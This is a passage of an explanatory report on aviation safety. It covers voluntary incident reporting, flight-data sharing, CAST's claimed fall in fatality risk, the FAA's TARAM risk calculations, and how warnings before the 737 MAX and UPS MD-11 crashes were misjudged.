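Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish anyone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years. Pilots therefore have more personal reason to report events in which they may have broken a rule than to report hazards that put nobody's licence at risk.

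The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of that month's reports and mechanics sent 3%. Since 1976 NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations able to act on them, about one alert for every 280 reports.

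In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own airline. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report and agrees on a remedy, such as retraining. The FAA generally takes no action against someone whose report the committee accepts, but the committee does not accept reports of deliberate or criminal acts. The committee knows who sent each report, so it can ask them questions. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway and reported it through ASAP. The pilots explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, and it turned out that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights.

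### Flight data and the shared national system

In flight-data monitoring, an airline routinely downloads the recordings from its aircraft, and software flags flights that exceed set limits, for instance by descending too fast on approach. This can reveal events that nobody was willing to report. Since the recordings also cover uneventful flights, the airline can calculate how often such events happen. But analysts cannot tell from the data why a crew flew as it did, so they also need the crew's account.

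The EU requires monitoring for larger airliners. In the United States it is voluntary, and PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026) notes that the FAA must approve an airline's plan before the airline can join the official programme.

Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) has pooled US flight data and safety reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, handles the confidential data so that neither the FAA nor rival airlines need to hold it. *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* describes how an airline can compare its own rate of events, such as terrain warnings, with the combined rate of the other members. According to the FAA, 46 scheduled airlines were members by 2018, and the membership as a whole accounted for 99% of US airline operations.

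| Source | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU occurrence reports | Events on a legal list, plus voluntary reports | The employer and national authority; regulators and accident investigators across the EU, without names |
| ASRS | Anything the reporter thinks affects safety | NASA; the public can search selected reports without names |
| ASAP | Employees' reports, including their own mistakes | The airline, the FAA and usually the union, through their committee |
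| Flight-data monitoring | Recordings of routine flights | A small team at the airline |
| ASIAS | Pooled reports and flight data | MITRE's analysts; members see their own results beside combined figures |

Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also keeps useful information from people who could act on it. HSToday reported in 2021 that government auditors had found the FAA's own inspectors could not see national trends from ASIAS. The NTSB gained access only through a special agreement. According to Flying, the agreement lets it check whether an accident was an isolated event or part of a wider problem. Data can also be collected but not analysed, and the NTSB (2026) listed this among the failings behind the 2025 collision near Washington.

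### From false alarms to a remedy

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a voluntary partnership of US government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions that chooses remedies for the whole industry. It began in 1997, after 13 major accidents killed 841 people on US airlines in 30 months. In an article for Flight Safety Foundation (2007), Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described how it worked.

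The team started with accidents. One group reconstructed ten crashes in which crews had flown working aircraft into the ground, then listed 106 possible remedies and scored each for effectiveness. Another group judged whether the remedies were technically possible, affordable and quick enough to introduce. A similar study of landing accidents added 192 remedies, and the team reduced the two lists to 13 projects.

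Incident data later revealed problems with the remedies themselves, such as terrain warning systems. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) stated that no crew with a working modern system had ever flown a sound aircraft into the ground. But pilots' voluntary reports showed that the systems sometimes gave warnings when there seemed to be no danger, and that crews were becoming less attentive to the warnings. ASIAS analysts identified the conditions that triggered the unnecessary warnings, and CAST adopted two projects to reduce them.

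The FAA says that reports of such warnings then fell, but gives no figures. The drop could also mean that pilots had grown tired of filing reports. Flight data would be a better check, since it can show how often the warnings sounded. The danger was real. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit a mountain, killing all 45 people on board. Investigators found that the captain had switched off the terrain warnings because he assumed the system's map was wrong.

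### The claimed 83% fall in fatality risk

The FAA says that fatality risk on US airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. CAST measures this risk much as IATA does, counting an accident that kills half the people on board as half an aircraft lost. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* gives CAST's baseline for 1987 to 2000 as the equivalent of 43.9 full aircraft lost in about 118 million departures, or 0.37 per million. An 83% fall would bring that to 0.06 per million, or about one in 16 million.

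The FAA does not show its calculation, but later figures make the claim plausible. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts the equivalent of 13.9 full aircraft lost over 23 years. The table assumes departures continued at the baseline's average of 8.4 million a year.

| | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft | 77 | 65 |
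| Departures (millions) | 118 | 194 (assumed) |
| Accidents per million departures | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Average share of people on board who died | 57% | 21% |
| Fatality risk per million departures | 0.37 | 0.07 |

By this estimate, the risk fell by 81%. The accident rate only halved, and the rest of the fall came from accidents killing a smaller share of the people on board. We would expect this if CAST's early projects worked, because loss of control in flight and crashes of working aircraft into the ground made up four-fifths of the baseline risk, and few people survive either kind of accident.

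Matthews gave a different figure, a 73% reduction by the end of the 2007 fiscal year, which came from a model. Analysts took each baseline accident, weighted it by severity and estimated how far the projects would have reduced its risk. Suppose one crash killed everyone on board and the projects would have had a 60% chance of preventing it, while another killed a fifth of those on board and they would have had a 50% chance. The estimated reduction is then

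(1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.2) ≈ 58%

The 73% is therefore a forecast built on expert judgement. It does not confirm that the projects caused the fall in the accident record.

The FAA credits the 83% fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, published the same wording. Some of the fall may also be luck, because the baseline includes an unusually bad run of accidents just before the industry founded CAST. The kinds of accident that became rarer suggest that CAST deserves a substantial share of the credit, but the figures don't show how much. Matthews put the plan's cost at $540 million over 13 years and the expected savings at more than $670 million a year, so the plan would have paid for itself even if it had achieved only a tenth of those savings.

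### What a change in the number of reports means

NASA called a 2023 surge in ASRS reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a shared ASAP for charter operators, saw its monthly reports fall from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested safer flying, better weather and lower participation as possible reasons. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the year's decline encouraging and said the foundation would watch for "reporting fatigue".

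Both readings may be right, because the number of reports depends on how many events happen and how many of those people report. If 2,000 events happen in a year and staff report half, there are 1,000 reports. If events then fall by 10% and staff report 60% of them, there are 1,080 reports, an 8% rise even though flying has become safer. Some events also leave no trace. Downer, writing for LSE, gives the example of an air traffic controller who almost confuses two call signs and never realises it.

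Reported incidents on Norway's railways rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The rise could reflect more danger, more alert staff or more complete reporting, and Elvik and Voll (2014) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*. Accidents per reported incident fell sharply until 2007 and then levelled off. They took this fall as a sign that staff were controlling hazards better, but judged the evidence inconclusive. The ratio could hardly have identified the cause, since it falls whenever people report more incidents, even if nothing else changes.

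Automatic counts avoid this problem but can still be hard to interpret. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision in a month of surveillance data from four US airports.

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
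|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

No taxiway collisions happened at any of the airports. A high rate of near collisions might mean that an airport is more dangerous, or that its controllers and pilots are better at keeping aircraft close together safely. Georgetown's article says near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by these counts Atlanta's rate was about 11% lower.

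In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996 and found that those with more incidents had slightly lower passenger death risk, with a correlation of −0.10. For serious but non-fatal accidents, the correlation was −0.34. With only ten airlines, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 in either direction to stand out from chance, and careful airlines may report more incidents, so these results do not show that incidents make an airline safer. But they give no support for ranking airlines' safety by their incidents.

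### Whether airlines learn from near misses

Airlines might learn from incidents even if incidents are a poor basis for ranking airlines. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley tested this in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), using records from 1990 to 2007. The records covered 64 US airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). They used a statistical model for counts of rare events that in effect compares each airline with itself at other times, so lasting differences between airlines cannot produce the result.

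Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. Madsen explained that airlines learn from a near miss when it belongs to a recognised category that has caused accidents before, and that otherwise they tend to treat the safe outcome as a success. One example is Southwest flight 1455, which ran off a short runway at Burbank, California, in 2000 after a steep, fast approach. Pilots had made such approaches before without an accident.

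The study cannot show what airlines would have gained by studying the less obvious events, and its data end in the year ASIAS began. There are also too many errors to investigate each one. Madsen told Claims Journal that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights. At IATA's recent rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, that means nearly four million flights with an error for every fatal accident.

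### Accidents that no incident report foretells

René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, argued in 2001 that incident reports become less useful as a system becomes very safe. By then, people have dealt with any single failure that could cause a disaster. The remaining accidents happen when several factors coincide, each too minor to cause even a serious incident on its own.

Suppose five minor conditions must coincide to cause a crash, and each is independently present on one flight in twenty. All five will coincide on about one flight in 3.2 million. Each condition is so common that staff have little reason to report it. Twenty such conditions can form 15,504 groups of five, and nobody knows in advance which group would cause a crash.

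In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker quotes Amalberti and goes further, arguing that accidents in very safe systems follow normal work rather than incidents. Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83 that crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A long screw turning inside a nut moved the aircraft's horizontal tail up and down. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wore away until it could no longer hold the tail, and the crew lost control.

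The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours and later added a regular check of thread wear. Alaska Airlines lengthened both intervals in stages.

| | Hours between greasing | Hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
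| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | About 9,550 |

After 1985 no extension lengthened the greasing interval by more than 60%, but by 1996 the interval was more than seven times the original. The regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. Each period without a failure seemed to justify the next extension, although it was evidence only about aircraft greased at the shorter interval. Because thread wears slowly, the effect of an extension might not appear for years.

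None of this counted as an incident. Before 1985, missing a wear check at 2,500 hours might have counted as one, but by 1996 the schedule allowed nearly four times as long between checks. Mechanics greased the screw at night from the basket of a lift, reaching through openings barely wide enough for a hand, and saw nothing unusual to report. In 1997 a check of the aircraft that later crashed found wear at the permitted limit. A later check gave a better reading, and the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the part.

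The case supports Dekker on incident reports but not on precursors in general. The manufacturer introduced the check because airlines had reported unexpectedly fast wear after only a year of flying the earlier DC-9. The check measured this wear, but mechanics did not have to keep the results and the manufacturer did not ask for them. A record of wear across the fleet might have revealed the trend even if no one had recognised an incident. The recovered screw also showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled time, so the drift in the schedule was not the only problem.

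### How investigators use the reports

Macrae (2007) replies to Amalberti in *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, drawing on how airline safety investigators work. Macrae interviewed 26 investigators at five airlines and two national agencies, and spent about 400 hours watching those at the largest airline, which handled some 8,000 reports a year.

The investigators believed that accidents come from unlucky combinations of ordinary failures. One said that every factor behind the Concorde crash happened every day. They therefore asked what had stopped each incident from becoming a catastrophe, and what protection would have remained if that had failed too, rather than trying to predict which incident would lead to an accident. They considered a genuine terrain warning as bad as an incident can get, even when the system worked and the crew climbed away safely, because no other defence remained. A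 collision warning worried them less if the crew and air traffic control had already seen the other aircraft.

Strengthening a weak defence protects against many combinations of failures at once, so nobody needs to know in advance which combination would be fatal. This also makes a single report useful. In one case, passengers noticed an electrical smell from the entertainment system. Engineers blamed debris, cleaned it out and switched the system back on for the return flight, but a later inspection found screws driven through the wiring. The investigators were concerned about both the faulty wiring and how easily the engineers had settled on the wrong cause.

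Macrae later wrote in *The invisible work of risk management*, published in Risk and Regulation, that investigators were deeply sceptical of the formal likelihood and severity scores they were supposed to use. Their own judgement may well be better, but the fieldwork did not test whether airlines that rely on it have fewer accidents. The method also depends on someone sending a report. An investigator who asked what would hold the MD-83's tail if the thread wore out would have found that very little would, but the mechanics who greased the screw had no reason to send a report that would prompt the question.

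## Finding and correcting a flaw in aircraft already in service

A report of a broken part protects other aircraft only if somebody correctly judges how dangerous the fault is and gets it fixed across the fleet. The manufacturer and the regulator share this work, usually with only a few events to go on. Boeing and the FAA had warnings before the second 737 MAX crash, in 2019, and before a UPS MD-11 cargo jet crashed at Louisville in 2025, but they misjudged the danger both times.

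### From a report to an order

In the US, 14 CFR 21.3 gives manufacturers 24 hours to report failures, including significant cracks, corrosion and weakness in an aircraft's main structure. The EU's counterpart, point 21.A.3A of its design rules, allows 72 hours after the manufacturer identifies a possible unsafe condition. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 reports (at most one in 40) lead to airworthiness directives.

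The FAA's standing order *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* sets out how staff should sort the reports. A senior engineer or a small group looks at each one first. If the risk is negligible, they take no further action but keep the report on file so that analysts can look for trends. If a fault looks urgent, the FAA can issue an emergency directive before finishing the risk calculations, as its European counterpart did for Airbus A320 software in November 2025. An engineer investigates the remaining faults and calculates the risk. If the risk is above two-thirds of the FAA's guideline, the case goes to a Corrective Action Review Board, which includes engineers from several disciplines and specialists in maintenance, production and flight testing.

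If the board decides that no order is necessary, the FAA watches for further reports or publishes advice. If the board wants an order, it has to weigh how much each possible correction would reduce the risk, what it would cost and how soon airlines could carry it out. Inspections can start quickly because they need no new parts, but they leave the flaw in place and rely on mechanics to find the damage. A redesigned part removes the flaw but takes longer to develop and install, so the FAA may order repeated inspections first and a permanent change later.

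Grounding the fleet removes the risk at once. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), only the FAA Administrator can order a grounding, and no calculated level of risk makes one mandatory.

An airworthiness directive specifies which aircraft it covers, what work they need and by when. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before issuing one. Once the deadline has passed, an airline that has not done the work breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft. FAA inspectors check airlines' maintenance, and the engineers responsible for the design must use the inspectors' findings to track whether airlines are making the corrections across the fleet.

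### How the FAA puts a number on a fault

For airliners, the FAA's engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). It produces one figure for the whole fleet and another for a single person on board:

expected deaths = failures per flight hour × flight hours left in the fleet's life × chance that a failure causes an accident × share of people on board killed × people on board

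individual risk per flight hour = failures per flight hour × chance that a failure causes an accident × share of people on board killed

The flight hours come from the number of aircraft, their daily use and the years they have left. The 2025 draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives these guidelines for aircraft that carry at least 150 people:

| Decision | Measure | Guideline |
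|---|---|---|
| Whether to order a correction | Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life | 3 |
| Whether to order a correction | Individual risk per flight hour | 1 in 10 million |
| How long the correction may take | Expected deaths until the fleet is corrected | 3, or 1 after a fatal airline crash |
| Whether to act urgently | Individual risk per flight hour | 1 in 1 million |
| Whether to stop carrying passengers | Individual risk per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 |

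For an aircraft with 150 people on board, a limit of three expected deaths corresponds to about a 2% chance of one crash that kills everyone. For smaller aircraft, the FAA uses a limit of 0.02 accidents without survivors, so that faults are not left uncorrected merely because few people are on board.

Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million flight hours on a type with 500 aircraft. Each carries 150 people, flies nine hours a day and has 20 years of service left. The fleet will fly about 33 million more hours, so the fault should appear 3.3 times. If it causes a crash 1% of the time and a crash kills everyone, the expected number of deaths is

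3.3 × 0.01 × 150 ≈ 4.9

The fault therefore needs correcting, although it adds only one in a billion to a passenger's risk per flight hour. The fleet would take about 12 years to reach three expected deaths, which leaves time to make the change during routine maintenance. If the fault caused a crash every time, the same fleet would reach three expected deaths in about six weeks. The FAA asks for correction as soon as is reasonably practical in either case, but the estimated chance that the fault causes a crash largely determines how much time there seems to be.

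The example assumes that the fault is equally likely in every hour. Metal fatigue becomes more likely with age, so engineers use a different formula for it:

share of parts that have failed by age t = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and β describes how steeply failures rise with age. For cracks in aluminium, the FAA suggests a β of 4. About 0.4% of parts would have failed by a quarter of η, and 6% by half of η. This doubling of age multiplies the total number of failures by about 15, so a good record from a young fleet is poor evidence about the same aircraft when they are old.

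For cracks, engineers must also estimate the chance that nobody finds the damage before it becomes dangerous. The handbook says this chance is generally very small. It tells engineers to use best estimates throughout rather than assume the worst, because exaggerating risks would draw staff away from worse problems. This is sensible when the estimates are good, but it leaves no margin if one of them is badly wrong.

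### What the National Academies found wrong

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required an independent review of the FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the National Academies carried out. The FAA gave the review committee its MAX analysis but declined to discuss it, so the committee evaluated only the method.

The committee considered the basic formulas reasonable and found most of the weaknesses in their inputs. Manufacturers and airlines had no explicit agreement to supply data, and requests to the shared national system could take months. Engineers often had to use their own judgement instead, but the FAA's guidance did not explain how to estimate the resulting uncertainty. They also had no proper way to estimate how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics would carry out the actions the analysis assumed. The FAA had only one recognised expert on the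 method. The committee made 13 recommendations, including independent review of the results and a large effort to measure how crews perform in different circumstances.

The FAA has acted on some of this. Its order now requires someone other than the analyst to review each assessment before the board sees it, and recommends checking how much the result changes when an uncertain input changes. The draft handbook advises varying only one or two inputs at a time, because setting them all to their worst values would be unrealistic. But the committee had already objected that varying inputs one at a time does not measure their combined uncertainty.

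### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep nose-up angles they tend to push the nose higher. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. If the pilots corrected the tail with their electric switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

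On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the electric power to the tail and landed safely.

The FAA issued a directive on 7 November. FlightGlobal reported that it required airlines to tell pilots how to recover if false readings made the tail push the nose down, but did not mention MCAS. FAA engineers completed a TARAM analysis on 3 December. They projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

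Fifteen crashes is hundreds of times the lifetime guideline, so the analysis clearly showed that a correction was needed. The risk it implied for the next few months was much lower. International Business Times gives the assumed working life as 45 years. If all 4,800 aircraft flew that long, 15 crashes would mean one per 14,400 aircraft-years. Only about 350 were flying that winter, so the expected wait for a crash was about 41 years. That fleet would take ten months to reach 0.02 expected crashes, or three expected deaths if each aircraft carried 150 people.

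The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Steve Dickson, who became FAA Administrator in 2019, later said the FAA's analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require the change. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable fit both. On 10 March 2019, 14 weeks after the FAA finished its analysis, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

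The error was in the assumed share of crews who would fail to recover. Fifteen crashes at a failure rate of 1% imply 1,500 false activations of MCAS over the fleet's life, or one per 144 aircraft-years. At that rate, 350 aircraft would have had about 0.8 activations between the November directive and the Ethiopian crash. There was one, so the estimate of how often sensors would fail looks reasonable. But if only 1% of crews failed to recover, that activation had a 1% chance of causing a crash. Including both Lion Air flights, two of the three crews known to have faced the fault lost their aircraft. Even with so few cases, the 95% confidence range for the share of crews who fail is 9% to 99%, all of it above the assumed 1%.

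The table repeats the calculation with other values, assuming that each aircraft flies nine hours a day and that nobody survives a crash.

| Crews who fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Individual risk per flight hour | Time for 350 aircraft to reach 0.02 expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 1 in 47 million | 10 months |
| 10% | 150 | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 month |
| 50% | 750 | 1 in 950,000 | 6 days |

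At 50%, the individual risk exceeds the FAA's guideline for urgent action. In December 2018 the only direct evidence was two flights with the fault, one of which had crashed. The directive gave some reason to expect better outcomes, since neither Lion Air crew had received its instructions, but hardly enough to justify a figure of 1%. A stricter time limit would have helped little. After a fatal airline crash, the draft handbook sets a limit of one expected death, which would have allowed just over three months, about the time that passed before the second crash.

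There were also reasons to doubt that pilots would react so reliably. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The House Transportation Committee found a Boeing document from March 2014 warning that false air data could set off one of these alarms, a continuous shaking of the 737's control column that the crew could not stop. The document recommended a system to provide a substitute airspeed reading. An engineer later complained that managers had rejected the idea because of its cost and its effect on pilot training.

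The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that moves the stabilizer in the tail, as the directive instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Counting the crews who would remember the procedure therefore does not measure how many would survive.

China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, after a new analysis the day before, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it, so this correction depends far less on crews reacting in time.

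### UPS flight 2976

On an MD-11, two metal lugs at the back of each wing engine's mounting pylon hold a bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches the pylon to the wing. On 4 November 2025 both lugs on the left side broke as UPS flight 2976 took off from Louisville. The engine and pylon tore away, and the aircraft climbed no higher than about 30 feet before it crashed. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. One of the 12 died 51 days later, outside the 30-day limit that accident statistics normally use.

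The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, reports that the steel ring around the bearing, called the race, had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove on its inner surface and accounted for about 75% of the break. Evidence from the NTSB's hearing that May showed the broken race put extra strain on the lugs, which then cracked too.

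Investigators found ten earlier failures of the same kind of bearing. Aviation Week's account of the hearing shows how Boeing, UPS and the FAA dealt with them.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A race broke in half and bent a lug | Boeing advised replacing the parts; investigators found no sign of a formal safety review |
| August 2007 | A race broke on a FedEx aircraft | FedEx told the FAA; nothing shows that Boeing knew of the break |
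| September 2007 | A race broke and a lug cracked after 6,058 flights | Boeing told the FAA it was "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | Boeing recommended a redesigned bearing | UPS decided that no action was necessary |
| 2008 to early 2009 | Boeing received three more reports, one of a deformed lug | Boeing treated a UPS case as part of the 2007 one |
| February 2011 | Boeing updated its advice without mentioning lug damage | UPS again took no action |
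| 2014 | Boeing asked to postpone the first detailed lug inspection from 19,900 flights to 29,260 | The FAA approved |
| 2020 to 2022 | Three more bearings failed | The last report reached neither Boeing nor the FAA |

Boeing learned of seven of the ten failures and the FAA learned of four, with only two known to both. But Boeing's judgement that a broken race could not bring down the aircraft mattered more than the number of reports. Its engineers believed that a crack in a lug would hardly grow and that if one lug failed, the other would hold. In TARAM's terms, they set the chance that a bearing failure causes an accident at practically zero. Multiplying that chance by the number of bearing failures still gave a risk of practically zero, so each new report looked harmless.

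The reports contradicted this judgement. By early 2009 Boeing had heard of three cases in which a broken race accompanied a bent, cracked or deformed lug. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that information about the cracked lug in 2007 never entered the formal process, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had. Boeing no longer has the analysis of the 2002 case and could not explain why its staff treated only some of the failures as reportable.

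An earlier warning dates from the time of the DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor. In 1980, McDonnell Douglas issued a bulletin that described a failure of this part as a "safety of flight condition", according to Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Boeing, which bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, reached the opposite conclusion in its 2011 letter to airlines.

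As a second defence, Boeing relied on mechanics to look at the assembly every 30 months and notice a race that had slipped out of place. After the crash, UPS examined its 26 remaining MD-11s and found broken races on three of them, so the chance of missing this damage was not very small. The aircraft that crashed had made about 21,000 flights, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The original limit of 19,900 flights would therefore have required a detailed inspection of its lugs before the crash, although that inspection might not have found a crack.

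The crash grounded the world's MD-11s. In May 2026 the FAA allowed them to fly again with redesigned bearings and more frequent inspections, but UPS had already retired its MD-11s. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and FAA officials have acknowledged misunderstanding the risk. UPS says it did not require the more thorough inspections because Boeing had wrongly told it that a bearing failure would not endanger the aircraft. As of July, the NTSB had not formally determined the cause, and its final report was expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

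### A record of aircraft and corrections together

Manufacturers and regulators keep removing faults from airliners, so an airliner's accident record is evidence about its design and this corrective work combined. The same aircraft would have had a worse record without this work, and the record can get worse if the work deteriorates.

Suppose 75 faults serious enough to need a directive enter a fleet each year, and each lasts an average of two years before airlines correct it. About 150 such faults are then present at any time. If slower reporting or analysis extends the average to three years, the number rises to 225 and the risk from them grows by half, even though the designs are no worse. The difference might take years to appear in the accident count.

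This also affects how to count crashes whose cause has since been corrected. The MAX's first two years are poor evidence about its present software, but excluding every accident with a corrected cause would give almost any aircraft type a nearly spotless record. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes still show that Boeing and the FAA let a dangerous fault into service and failed to recognise its urgency after the first crash. Passengers on newer Boeing types depend on the same two organisations to avoid repeating those failures.

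Years without an accident do not prove that no correction was necessary. Before November 2025, no MD-11 had crashed because of a broken engine-mount bearing. The fault was therefore absent from the type's accident record for 23 years after it was first reported, while aircraft with broken bearings kept flying and their flights counted as safe.

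## Learning from fatal accidents, and what it costs

Boeing recommended a redesigned bearing for the MD-11's engine mounts in 2008, but airlines did not have to fit it until a crash had killed 15 people. Critics call making safety rules only after people have died "tombstone safety". The criticism is fair when regulators knew of a hazard and did not act, but less fair when nobody understood the hazard until an aircraft crashed. Some important knowledge about aircraft came from such crashes.

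### The tombstone agency

Barry Popik's *Tombstone Agency* traces the phrase "tombstone agency" to 1977, when James King, a member of the NTSB, asked whether his own agency had to wait for accidents. Mary Schiavo, Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, made the phrase famous in June 1996 when she applied it to the FAA at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (*Aviation Safety*, 1996). Six weeks earlier, ValuJet flight 592 had caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. FAA staff had inspected ValuJet almost 5,000 times before the crash, but the airline stopped flying only afterwards.

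David Hinson, who then ran the FAA, answered with the accident record. US airlines had one fatal accident per 860,000 or so departures in 1978 and one per 1.82 million in 1995. The risk had more than halved, but this does not answer Schiavo's complaint that the same improvement could have been made with fewer deaths. The accident rate can fall even under a regulator that corrects each hazard only after a crash, as long as it removes old hazards faster than new ones appear.

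Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, tested whether the nickname fits by studying six crashes between 1988 and 1999 that each killed at least 100 people on a US airline. They combined inspections, penalties and new rules into one score, giving more weight to the activities that experts thought improved safety most, and compared the year before each crash with the year after. The score rose by 5% to 268% after the four crashes in the United States and fell by about a tenth after the two abroad.

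If rises and falls were equally likely, four rises out of four would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The largest rise followed the ValuJet crash, but ValuJet was a young airline that had grown very fast, so the FAA might have inspected it more anyway. Even a diligent regulator would step up its work after a crash, because a crash is new evidence. The study shows that the FAA reacts to accidents, but not that it neglected hazards before them.

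### From crash to remedy

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35 people. The British airline BOAC stopped its Comet flights, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and resumed the flights on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Engineers then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. It burst from a fatigue crack at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

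De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the Comet entered service, and its test section had lasted about 18,000 pressurisations. The two aircraft that crashed had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier put the test section under twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in ordinary Comets. Manufacturers afterwards kept a separate airframe for fatigue tests and designed fuselages to stop a crack from spreading.

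The McDonnell Douglas DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against its latches. A baggage handler could force the handle shut when the latches had not fully closed. If the door then blew open in flight, air rushed out of the hold and the pressure in the cabin above pushed the floor down onto the control cables. This happened to an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario on 12 June 1972. The floor only partly collapsed, and the crew landed safely with all 67 people on board.

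The NTSB recommended a better lock and vents in the floor. The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, but it accepted the manufacturer's promise to send airlines service bulletins, which they were free to ignore. On 3 March 1974, a door of the same design opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The factory's records listed a plate to strengthen the lock as fitted, but nobody had fitted it. The FAA then required changes to the door, and in 1975 it required stronger or vented floors in wide-body aircraft.

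Remedies for mid-air collisions took much longer.

| Date | Collision | Deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1956 | Two airliners over the Grand Canyon | 128 | Congressional hearings and more radar |
| April and May 1958 | Two airliners, each with a military jet | 61 | A law creating what is now the FAA |
| September 1978 | Boeing 727 and a light aircraft, San Diego | 144 | More hearings and tighter control of local airspace |
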